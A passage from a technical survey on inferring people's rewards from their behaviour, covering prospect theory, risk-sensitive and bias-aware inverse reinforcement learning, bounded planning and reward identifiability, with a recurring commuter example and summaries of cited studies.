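v(y) = k₊ (y − y₀)^ζ₊ if y > y₀, and −k₋ (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ otherwise

If k₋ is larger than k₊, a loss counts for more than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. Studies usually find exponents below 1, which imply that people avoid risks with gains and take risks with losses.

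Changing the reference point can reverse a choice, even with both exponents at 0.88 and the true probabilities. If the commuter thinks of a clear 30-minute drive as normal, the train is a sure loss of ten minutes and the car is a one-in-five chance of losing sixty. The losses come to 10^0.88 = 7.6 for the train and 0.2 × 60^0.88 = 7.3 for the car, so she drives. If she thinks of a 90-minute jam as normal, the train is a sure gain of fifty minutes, worth 50^0.88 = 31.3, and the car is a four-in-five chance of gaining sixty, worth 0.8 × 60^0.88 = 29.4, so she takes the train, although the journeys are the same.

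People also tend to overweight small probabilities. In cumulative prospect theory, the version of 1992, each gain's weight is W(chance of doing at least this well) − W(chance of doing better), where

W(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. Tversky and Kahneman estimated c at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, estimated the exponents at 0.88, and estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. With these values, a jam with a probability of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.26, and a clear road with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of only 0.61.

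With these estimates and the train as the reference point, the drive is as bad as a trip that always takes 47.6 minutes. The commuter would choose it only if the enjoyment of driving were worth at least 19 minutes to them, whereas someone indifferent to risk would need only two minutes' worth. An observer who switched to textbook prospect theory would therefore infer from the same mornings that the commuter enjoys driving much more.

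### Inferring risk attitudes from driving

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first IRL method based on coherent risk measures. The method starts with every possible distribution and uses each observed action to rule some out. It assumes the action was the best available and calculates the highest expected cost that any distribution consistent with this assumption could give it. The person can't have judged the action to be worse than this, so any distribution that gives it a higher expected cost isn't in her set. The remaining distributions always include her true set.

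Ten people played a driving game with a joystick to test the method. Each had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the lead car switched at random to one of five speed settings, and a timer on the screen showed when the next change was due. The players knew the five settings but not their probabilities. The program learned from one minute of each person's driving and predicted another minute.

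The timing of the leader's speed changes helped the researchers separate what people wanted from how they felt about risk. There were no surprises for a second or two after each change, so the researchers could use ordinary IRL to infer the cost function from those moments. They then inferred the risk envelope from what people did just before a change. Some dropped back each time in case the leader slowed down, while others stayed close throughout.

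The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better than a risk-neutral one for eight of the ten people, by as much as about 30%. It did slightly worse for one, and for another its error was twice as large (11.6 against 5.6). That last result cancels most of the gain, leaving average errors of 5.85 and 5.96 over all ten people. For this person the inferred set covered almost every possible distribution, which Majumdar and colleagues suggest may mean too little training data. The program starts with every possible distribution and only narrows the set, so too little data makes anyone look extremely cautious.

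Singh and colleagues then moved the game to a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, again with ten people. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with a probability of 30%, or changed lanes with a probability of 10%. They replaced the slicing method, which becomes impractical when people plan several changes ahead, with a Boltzmann model in which the probability of a manoeuvre falls exponentially with its risk-adjusted cost. They fitted the cost function and the risk envelope together by maximum likelihood.

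This time, predictions of the distance to the leader improved for all ten people, by 2.6% to 22.0% and by 10.6% on average. Predictions of relative speed improved for nine. The largest gain was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. The probabilities of braking in that driver's inferred set ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, far above the true 0.3. The set inferred for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back was close to the true probability, and both models predicted that driver's behaviour about equally well.

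These results are encouraging, but each person drove for only a couple of minutes, and the test used the same game as the training. The distorted probabilities also may not reflect an attitude to risk, because nobody told the players the odds. In the joystick game, each random change had only a 2.5% chance of making the leader slow down, so in a minute with thirty changes there was nearly an even chance that it never did. Someone who hung back may have disliked risk, or may have had little idea how often the leader slowed down.

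Singh and colleagues prove that the slicing method eventually predicts every action correctly, but the proof covers only single decisions with a known, strictly convex cost function and unlimited error-free demonstrations. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) wrote that whether IRL can identify a coherent risk measure in general "largely remains unresolved".

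### Utilities, surprises and prospect theory in practice

Ratliff and Mazumdar apply the value function to surprises. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the number that solves

E[ v( R(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) ) ] = 0

so that pleasant and unpleasant surprises balance. Suppose that v is linear on each side of zero but disappointments count three times as much as pleasant surprises. The commuter's value for the car is then −55.7, because a clear road is a pleasant surprise of 25.7 minutes and a jam a disappointment of 34.3, and 0.8 × 25.7 equals 3 × 0.2 × 34.3. If pleasant surprises count three times as much instead, the value is −34.6.

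Their algorithm assumes a known reward and Boltzmann choice, and adjusts the parameters of v to make the observed actions as probable as possible. They tested it on simulated agents moving around a grid with good and bad squares, where 7% of moves didn't go as intended. When the algorithm used the same kind of value function as the agent, the recovered policy was nearly right. When it fitted an entropic function to an agent that followed prospect theory, the average error in the policy was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.015 for the right kind of function. The entropic function curves in only one direction, so it can't represent an agent that is cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses.

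Even so, the wrong model reproduced the agent's most likely path, so checking only that path would not have revealed the error. Ratliff and Mazumdar also modelled passengers deciding whether to wait for a cheaper ride, using real prices and travel times from Washington, D.C. The passengers were simulated, so the results don't show whether real passengers follow prospect theory.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon, Biyik and colleagues tested models of risky choice on people. Their starting example is a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but most people take the sure $100. A Boltzmann model based on average winnings can't predict this. Cumulative prospect theory predicted people's choices better than the Boltzmann model did in a driving task and a cup-stacking task with a robot, and robots that used it collaborated more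 safely and efficiently. However, the experimenters set the payoffs, so the studies tested how people respond to known rewards. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning doesn't know the rewards.

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Lazzati and Metelli return to expected utility and try to recover the whole function u. Because u applies to the total reward, a person's willingness to take a risk can depend on how things have gone so far. After a week of jams, the commuter might choose differently on Friday than she did on Monday. Lazzati and Metelli find that demonstrations generally narrow u only to a set of possible functions. For example, the commuter's trips take only 30, 40 or 90 minutes, so we can't infer from her choices how she would feel about a 60-minute trip.

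More recent work looks at the whole spread of results. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) aims to train a policy whose total rewards have the same distribution as the demonstrator's, not just the same average. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also considers whole distributions when inferring rewards. For the commuter, the distribution to match is 30 minutes on 56% of mornings, 40 on 30% and 90 on 14%. A policy that matches it takes the same risks as she does, but doesn't show why she takes them.

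*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2024) applies prospect theory to training language models, using single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs of answers. The method keeps the reference point, the diminishing effect of larger gains and losses, and separate weights for the two, but it replaces the usual power curve with a smoother one and leaves out probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that it did at least as well as training on pairs. This is evidence about a training method rather than about people, because raters who mark an answer face no gamble and developers can set the weights for gains and losses to whatever works best. In a later comparison in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), KTO did worse on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark than direct preference optimisation, which is based on the Boltzmann formula, in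 all four set-ups tested.

### When caution looks like daring

Apesteguia and Ballester showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) that in models combining curved utility with Boltzmann noise, increasing a person's risk aversion beyond some point can make them more likely to choose the gamble.

A trip saves y minutes compared with a jam, where y is 50 for the train and either 60 or 0 for the car. Utility is u(y) = (1 − exp(−ay))/a, a standard choice in which a larger a means more aversion to risk. The choice probabilities come from applying the Boltzmann formula to expected utility with β = 0.42.

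| Risk aversion a | Certainty equivalent of the drive | Predicted share of mornings by car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 minutes | 30% |
| 0.025 | 51 minutes | 17% |
| 0.1 | 74 minutes | 30% |
| 0.2 | 82 minutes | 40% |
| 1 | 88 minutes | 48% |

The woman in the fourth row dislikes the gamble so much that she would accept a guaranteed 82-minute trip to avoid it, yet the model predicts that she drives more often than someone who doesn't mind risk. As a grows, the curve flattens and the difference in utility between the options shrinks. The noise stays the same size, so it has more influence on her choices relative to her preference, and the probability that she drives approaches one half.

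An observer who sees her drive on 30% of mornings can't tell whether a is 0 or 0.1, and watching more mornings wouldn't help. If the observer picks the wrong value, predictions for other journeys could be far off.

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend making the person's attitude to risk random. In their model, she draws a value of her risk aversion, a, each time she chooses and then picks the best option for that value, so raising her typical aversion always makes her less likely to choose the gamble. Applying the Boltzmann formula to certainty equivalents, which are all in minutes, also works for the commuter, because the train's certainty equivalent is always 40. This method can still fail when two gambles have the same worst outcome, because extreme aversion makes their certainty equivalents nearly equal and her choice again approaches a coin toss.

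### Three commuters with the same habits

Even without this anomaly, we can't tell from a few choices between gambles why a person behaves as they do. Three hypothetical women each value the drive as highly as a trip certain to take 34.2 minutes, and choose with β = 0.146. The first is the entropic risk-seeker with λ = 0.05. The second is indifferent to risk but treats jams as if their probability were 7%. The third is indifferent to risk, knows the odds and gets pleasure from driving worth 7.8 minutes. All three take the car on 70% of mornings, and their choices differ only when the journey changes.

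| Commuter | Today | Drive always takes 42 minutes | Jams last 190 minutes instead of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes risk | 70% | 43% | 69% |
| Underweights jams | 70% | 43% | 45% |
| Enjoys driving | 70% | 70% | 11% |

Making the jams longer separates the first two explanations, which a fixed 42-minute drive can't tell apart. (Cheng and colleagues prove that an observer who can design such situations can pick out the right cost function and risk attitude from a finite list of candidates.)

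There may also be two explanations for a woman who acts as if traffic jams were rarer than they are. She may believe that they happen on 7% of mornings when the true figure is 20%, or she may know the true figure and give it too little weight. Telling her the odds would achieve nothing in the second case.

A taste for risk is just as hard to tell from a curved reward. The woman with a utility of −√t prefers the drive, but perhaps she has no liking for gambles and finds the ninetieth minute of a journey less annoying than the thirtieth. Both descriptions predict the same choices for a single morning. A choice without uncertainty could separate them, such as one between two trips of 60 minutes and a pair of trips lasting 30 and 90 minutes. If the curve describes how she feels about each journey, she prefers the uneven pair, since √30 + √90 is less than 2√60. If she counts every minute equally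 and the curve describes her attitude to risk over the total, she is indifferent, because both options add up to two hours.

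## How are other systematic errors in planning modelled?

An ideal planner in a Markov decision process follows the Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. Chan and colleagues use the equation to sort biases, because each part of it can go wrong separately. A Boltzmann average in place of the maximum gives noisy choice, and a transformed R gives a simple form of prospect theory. Other changes produce people who misjudge the odds, discount the future too steeply or stop planning too soon.

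| Bias | Part that changes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Transition probabilities | P̂ in place of P |
| Optimism | Transition probabilities | P̂ ∝ P × exp(ω[R + γV(s′)]) |
| Illusion of control | Transition probabilities | P̂ ∝ Pⁿ, with n above 1 |
| Myopia | Discount factor | a smaller γ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Shape of the discounting | weight 1/(1 + kd) on a reward d steps away |
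| Limited lookahead | Number of steps | V₀ = 0 and Vₕ = maxₐ Σ P[R + γVₕ₋₁], stopping at h |
| Peak bias | Sum of present and future reward | max{R, (1 − α)R + αV(s′)} in place of R + γV(s′) |

At α = 1, someone with a peak bias judges a holiday entirely by its best moment.

### Wrong odds

Suppose the commuter cares only about time and believes that jams happen on 10% of mornings. She expects the drive to take 36 minutes, four fewer than the train. With β = 0.212 per minute, the Boltzmann formula gives the observed 70%. An observer who uses the same β but assumes that she knows the true odds will conclude that she enjoys driving enough to make up for six extra minutes of travel. If someone told her the true odds, she would drive on only about 40% of mornings.

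Optimism and the illusion of control can have the same effect. An optimist with ω = 0.0135 per minute treats a true 20% chance of a jam as 10%, and so does a commuter with an illusion of control of n = 1.58. All three commuters therefore behave alike until the traffic changes.

| Commuter | Today | Drive takes 190 minutes in a jam instead of 90 | Jams on 60% of mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always believes 10% | 70% | 22% | 70% |
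| Optimist | 70% | 76% | 5% |
| Illusion of control | 70% | 22% | 0.2% |

The optimist drives more when jams get longer, because the worse an outcome is, the less likely she thinks it is. She now puts the chance of a jam at only 3%. A commuter with the illusion of control overestimates the chance of whichever outcome is more likely, so she overestimates the chance of a jam once jams are more likely than clear roads.

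### Finding out what someone believes

The commuter could tell an observer how often she expects a jam, but people can't always report their beliefs, especially about how a machine will respond when they operate it. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer such beliefs from behaviour. They assume that a person who seems to act badly may be acting well given mistaken beliefs about how the world works.

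In the first stage of their method, the observer watches the person do tasks with known rewards and looks for the beliefs about transition probabilities that make the person's actions most likely. The soft Bellman equation turns any guess about these beliefs, together with the known rewards, into action values, which give Boltzmann probabilities for the actions. In the second stage, the observer keeps the beliefs fixed and uses them to infer rewards in new tasks.

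Suppose the observer knows that the commuter cares only about time on days with an early meeting. If she believes that the probability of a jam is q, her log-odds of driving are β(10 − 60q). If she drives on 70% of those days, many combinations of β and q fit. If the train journey is then cut to 35 minutes and she drives on 45% of those days, only β = 0.212 and q = 0.1 fit both figures. Both values can be identified here because the observer knows her reward. If she might also enjoy driving, a believed jam probability of 10% with no enjoyment fits as well as one of 20% with enjoyment worth six minutes of travel time, however long the train takes.

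Reddy and colleagues also needed more than one task. When a person has a single target, the observer can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to it. Tasks with different targets rule out this explanation. As a further safeguard, the observer can assume that the person expects each action to have an effect that some real action could have.

In a simulated grid world, the two-stage method produced accurate reward estimates where ordinary IRL failed. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

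Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Unaided players often crashed, and their actions would have suited a slower version of the game better. The program used this slower version to work out where each player was trying to go, then fired whichever thruster would take the craft there in the real game. With this help, the players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

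This doesn't establish that the players believed the game was slower than it was. The craft also moved 30% more slowly with the program's help, which might make landing easier for anyone. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who behave this way may know the true dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less thought.

People's false beliefs can also mislead an observer who learns from their feedback. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, consider people who judge a robot's behaviour while holding mistaken beliefs about how its actions work, so their feedback misrepresents what they want.

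### Plans that people abandon

A small γ makes people impatient, but it doesn't make them change their minds. If someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow because of a low γ, she also prefers $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31 days, since the extra day always multiplies the later sum by the same γ. But many people who would take the $100 today would wait the extra day if both sums were a month away. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, so she takes the $100. A month ahead, the values are 100/31 = $3.23 and 110/32 = $3.44, so she plans to wait, but when the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100.

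Some formulas with a hyperbolic curve do not have this effect. To fit the bias into the Bellman equation, Chan and colleagues replace R + γV(s′) with (R + V(s′))/(1 + kV(s′)). For a single reward r that is d steps away, this gives 1/V = 1/r + kd. Postponing two rewards equally adds the same amount to 1/V for each, so the person never changes her mind about which she prefers.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, keep track of the delay explicitly. An action that the person imagines taking d steps from now has the expected utility

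EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

where U is the undiscounted utility and a′ is the action that she expects to take next. A naive planner predicts a′ as if her future self will discount from today's point of view, with a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated planner knows that her future self will start again from a delay of zero.

In their example, Alice sets out by the shortest route to a vegetarian café. The route takes her past a doughnut shop, where she stops and eats instead. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so if doughnuts had been her aim all along, she would have gone there.

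Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −9 a step later, when she regrets it, while the café is worth 5, and let k = 1. The nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps away, the one on her route is 6 and the café is 8. At the start, the café is worth 5/9 = 0.56 and the nearer doughnut shop is worth 10/6 − 9/7 = 0.38. When she is one step from the doughnut shop on her route, the doughnut is worth 10/2 − 9/3 = 2 and the café, three steps away, is worth 5/4 = 1.25.

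Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees that on the short route she will stop at the shop for a doughnut, which is worth only 0.30 to her from the start, so she takes a ten-step detour to the café, which is worth 5/11 = 0.45. Her detour looks like a series of mistakes to an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise.

Evans and colleagues infer the preferences and the bias together. Each hypothesis fully describes a person, including her utilities, beliefs and noise level, how steeply she discounts, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or consistent. They calculate the probability of the observed actions under each hypothesis on a grid and apply Bayes' rule. The observer concludes from Alice's walk that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

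Beth's beliefs could also explain her detour. If it passes a noodle shop that is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

In a longer example, someone eats doughnuts on two of three walks and goes to the café on the third. A model without the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 0.59 probability that she prefers the café. When they showed the same walks to 50 people, 54% judged that she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The two figures are close, but the 54% is also consistent with an even split.

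In the other, more informative experiments, 120 people learned that the walker knew all about the restaurants and saw earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation for walks like Alice's and Beth's. Others, who saw the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the same three explanations highest.

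Because Alice is fictional, these tests can show whether the model's inferences match human intuition, but not whether either is right about her. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

A person with limited lookahead ignores everything beyond a fixed horizon. Suppose the train takes 40 minutes and the drive takes 35 minutes every day, but after driving the commuter spends ten minutes looking for a parking space. If she looks one step ahead, she compares 35 minutes with 40 and drives, but if she looks two steps ahead, she compares 45 with 40 and takes the train. Discounting with γ = 0.9 would still count the parking as nine minutes, whereas one-step lookahead ignores it completely.

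A fixed horizon works badly when the only reward is far away. Someone who looks ten steps ahead in a maze and wants a gem twenty steps away sees no reward and so has no reason to prefer any direction. People in this position usually make part of a plan, carry it out and then plan again.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model this process with a search budget. The simulated planner explores possible future states one at a time and chooses which to explore next with probability

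P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/τ)

where f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and τ sets how erratic the search is. The budget is the maximum number of states explored. It is random, and with the settings in their main experiments it averages 38. When the budget runs out, the planner heads for the last state it selected, usually a promising one. It plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

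To infer a goal, a program keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It gives less weight to guesses that don't fit the person's moves and extends the remaining plans only when the person has gone beyond them, so it never needs a full solution for every possible goal. In one maze it took less than a second per step on average, while a standard Bayesian IRL method took about two and a half minutes.

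The maze contains three gems behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. Suppose someone picks up a key, sets off and then goes back for a second key. The Bayesian IRL method treats turning back as a random slip, so it still favours a gem that needs only one key. In a model that assumes a limited planner, turning back is strong evidence for the gem behind two doors, because it suggests that the person has only just noticed the second door. This model can also recognise a goal that the person has made unreachable by wasting a key.

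Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of a very small sample of eight people who watched ten such walks. The correlation was 0.89 for the limited planner and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. In a separate test on five people's play, the program identified the correct goal 79% of the time by three-quarters of the way through the maze. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a later version of the planner improves its action values with a little search at each step and then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, so errors can come from both limited search and noise.

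People also differ in how much they plan. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of computation as an unknown quantity b and infer it along with the goal:

P(behaviour | R) = Σ_b P(behaviour | R, b) P(b)

Here b controls how long a planning algorithm runs before it must answer. A chess player who searches two moves ahead will reliably protect her queen from immediate capture and miss a trap five moves deep. A Boltzmann model based on optimal values gives both blunders the same probability if they worsen her position equally and the alternatives are equally good. Jacob and colleagues tested their model on routes, the intended meaning of what people say, and human chess moves, and it did at least as well as Boltzmann models in all three. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill and task difficulty,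 which is some evidence that they measure more than noise.

### Foresight that varies from moment to moment

The same person may plan carefully on an empty road and hardly at all when a lorry is approaching. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite earlier experiments in which time pressure made planning shallower and the prospect of a large loss stopped people from planning further along that path. They also note that the IRL system for Google Maps predicted routes at least as well with a ten-step horizon as with an infinite one, although that system used the same horizon for everybody.

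Kim and colleagues start from adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function and a policy together until a classifier has difficulty telling the policy's behaviour from people's. They train several policies on one shared reward, each with a different depth h. A policy of depth h adds up rewards explicitly for h steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything later. The predicted behaviour is a mixture,

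π(a | s) = Σₕ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s)

where the weight on each depth depends on the current state. A separate program, the router, learns these weights.

They fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, then tested it on episodes kept out of training. Accuracy here means how often the person took the action the model rated most likely.

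| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying actions, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Limiting the planning depth accounts for over half the gain at the crossing, and letting the depth vary from state to state accounts for about half the gain on the highway.

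The depth estimates are less convincing. More anxious people varied their depth less at the crossing (a correlation of −0.30), but the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues controlled for task scores. More impulsive people changed depth more near other cars on the highway, but this measure was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model.

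### Why better prediction doesn't show that the reward is right

Adversarial IRL with varying foresight predicted people's actions better than the standard method, but the two methods inferred similar rewards. The correlation between these rewards was about 0.75 at the crossing and 0.86 on the highway, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Kim and colleagues trained the router after fixing the reward, so any accuracy it added came from a better account of how people plan, not from a better reward.

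Simple copying, which has no reward function, predicted actions most accurately. On the highway, a rule of thumb based on the time left before a collision matched the copying method's accuracy of 0.794. Neither method infers goals, so high predictive accuracy does not show that a method has identified people's goals.

Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the inferred rewards can't be checked against them. The game's scoring rule is not a reliable substitute, since a player may also care about looking careful or finishing the session early.

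Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

### Choosing what to fix and what to infer

All of these methods fix some facts about the demonstrator and infer others. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, turn this into a general scheme. A planner F takes a set of parameters θ, which can include the reward, the discount factor, beliefs and biases, and produces behaviour. The observer divides θ into a normative part, which the observer sets in advance, and a descriptive part, which the observer infers:

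behaviour = F(θ_norm, θ_desc)

Ordinary IRL infers only the reward and sets everything else to its rational value. The first stage of Reddy and colleagues' method instead fixes the reward and infers beliefs. Evans and colleagues infer nearly everything. Jarrett and colleagues are most interested in cases where an investigator can say what someone ought to want, such as correct diagnoses at a reasonable cost, and wants to know how that person falls short.

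Their main example is a planner that maximises

expected reward − c₁ I_action − c₂ I_model − c₃ I_belief

Here I_action measures how far the person's choices depart from a default policy, I_model how far her picture of the world departs from a neutral one, and I_belief how surprising her changes of belief are. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the weights on these three terms. A high c₁ keeps her close to the default policy. A low positive c₂ makes her optimistic, because the penalty for adopting a flattering picture of the world is small, and a negative c₂ makes her pessimistic. With a uniform default, a neutral picture of the world and no penalty on belief changes, the formula reduces to maximum causal entropy, with c₁ equal to 1/β.

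They tested the scheme on simulated doctors. Half the patients have the disease, and the doctor loses 1 point for each test, which is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 36. After two positive results in a row, the probability of disease is 84%, and after three it is 93%. An unbiased doctor waits for three. One biased doctor treats each result as stronger evidence than it is, and another interprets the results correctly but requires less evidence, so both tend to diagnose after two.

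Bayesian IRL attributes both doctors' haste to their values. For the doctor who over-reads tests, it estimates that the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 2.7 times the reward for a correct one. For the other doctor, it estimates 2.6 times. The true ratio is 3.6 for both, and the estimates are too close together to tell the doctors apart. When Jarrett and colleagues fixed the true reward in advance, they could recover each doctor's bias.

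Jarrett and colleagues then applied the scheme to decisions about brain scans for 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The doctors seemed much less optimistic about patients over 75, women and people with a genetic risk factor, which the researchers consider consistent with medical knowledge about risk. But the researchers had chosen the reward, including the cost of a scan relative to the value of a confident diagnosis. If doctors care more about certainty for older patients, that difference in values would appear in the results as a difference in bias. The researchers present their parameters only as an "as-if" description of behaviour and make no claim about how doctors actually think.

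### Errors that save effort

Subtracting a price for information from the reward suggests another way to think about biases. According to resource rationality, many apparent errors are a good use of limited time and computation. The person chooses an amount of thinking b to maximise

expected reward with b − cost of b

and then acts on whatever that much thinking produces. A chess player with ten seconds left would be foolish to search as deeply as one with an hour.

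If the commuter could correct her belief about jams by spending two hours with the traffic records, she would need about 86 mornings to recover that time, even if she never drove again, because her mistake wastes only 1.4 minutes a morning. Leaving the belief alone is sensible if she is moving house next month, but not if she will make the same journey for ten years.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues link their search budget to this view, since their simulated planners rarely make very long plans that take a lot of computation. The link is loose, because their planner draws its budget from the same distribution whatever is at stake, while a resource-rational person would think harder about a more important decision. The correlation that Jacob and colleagues found between inferred budgets and task difficulty fits the view better, but a person can also spend more effort on a hard problem than it is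 worth.

Resource rationality is useful to an observer because it limits which errors to expect. People should make more errors when thinking takes more effort and fewer when errors have worse consequences. If the commuter's new employer dismisses anyone who arrives late, a resource-rational commuter will look up how often the road jams, but one with a persistent false belief will still think it jams 10% of the time.

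The observer can't see how burdensome she finds thinking. If two hours with the traffic records would be tedious enough, it is rational for her to skip them, even if she then drives needlessly for ten years. Inferring this burden from her choices, along with her reward, adds another unknown to the problem.

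## If the model of the demonstrator is right, how much of the reward can be recovered?

An observer can't recover a demonstrator's whole reward function, even with unlimited observations of her behaviour and exact knowledge of the rule she uses to turn rewards into choices, including her rationality parameter β, discount factor γ and beliefs about the world. How much is missing depends on that rule, and a demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about her reward function than one who never does.

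### A demonstrator who never slips

If the demonstrator always takes a best action, the observer learns which actions are best but not by how much. Ruling out the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour, hardly helps. If each state has a single best action, the observer can give that action a reward of 1, or of 1,000, and give all the others zero. The demonstrator's behaviour is optimal either way. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) concludes that very little can be said about the reward in this case.

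If the commuter drove every morning, an observer who assumed optimal choice could infer only that her pleasure in driving is worth at least two minutes. In fact, she drives on 70% of mornings. Someone who always picks a best option can mix two options only if they are equally good, so the observer would have to conclude that her pleasure in driving is worth exactly two minutes. The observer would reach the same conclusion if she drove on 5% of mornings.

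### What the slips reveal

Under the Boltzmann formula, an observer who knows β can infer how much worse a mistake is than the better option from how often it is made. If β is 0.28 per minute and the commuter takes the car on 70% of mornings, the car is worth three minutes more to her than the train. This works only if she takes the train often enough for someone to count. If β were 5 per minute, the same three-minute difference would lead her to take the train about once in three million mornings.

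The formula gives differences only between actions in the same state. A problem with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 unknown rewards. The policy supplies four independent numbers per state, 40 in all, so ten numbers are missing, one for each state.

### Enjoying the drive, or having the car at work

The missing numbers matter because Q combines the immediate reward with everything that follows. Suppose that on days when the commuter drives, she can also use the car after work to go swimming. Her choices show that driving is worth three minutes more than the train in total, evening included. She may enjoy the drive itself by the equivalent of five minutes. Or she may not enjoy it at all, and having the car in the evening may be worth five minutes. (Discounting within a day is small enough to ignore.)

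When she has the car, her choices in the evening show how much she prefers the pool to going straight home, but not how much better an evening with the car is than one without it, because by then she can no longer choose whether to have the car.

Cao and colleagues proved that this is all that is missing when the demonstrator follows maximum causal entropy, the version of the Boltzmann model that builds the noise into the plan. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the value of each state:

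R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward (1/β) log π(a | s). This reward treats the demonstrator as never looking ahead, so it counts any value the commuter places on having the car in the evening as pleasure in the drive. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption.

### Potential shaping

Two reward functions from this set differ only in how they spread the reward over time. Ng, Harada and Russell described changes of this kind in 1999 and called them potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward with

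R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take two states, A with potential 0 and B with potential 10, and let γ be 0.9. The change in reward depends only on where a move starts and ends:

- from A to B, 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9
- from B to A, 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10
- staying in B, 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1
- staying in A, 0

A trip from A to B and back gains 9 and then loses 10 one step later, which counts as 9 after discounting, so the total is zero. Someone who starts in B loses 10 in total whether she leaves at once or stays forever, since losing 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In general, each move adds a potential that the next move subtracts, so the total is −Φ(starting state). Her actions can't change this total, so her best policy stays the same.

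The same holds if the Boltzmann formula uses the optimal action value Q\*. The policy determines Q\* up to a term that depends only on the state, and subtracting Φ(s) from every Q\*(s, a) also subtracts it from V(s). The reward, R = Q\* − γE[V(s′)], therefore changes by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). Skalse and colleagues (2023) proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping, and Skalse and Abate (2024) extended the analysis to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies in one framework.

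Further knowledge about the reward or the situation can narrow the set.

| Planner and what the observer knows | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Every reward with the same best actions, including zero |
| Boltzmann choice based on Q\* | Potential shaping |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping |
| The same, with one action's reward known in every state | Nothing |
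| The same, in two sufficiently different environments | A constant |
| The same, with a deadline and a reward that doesn't change over time | A constant, if the states are well enough connected |
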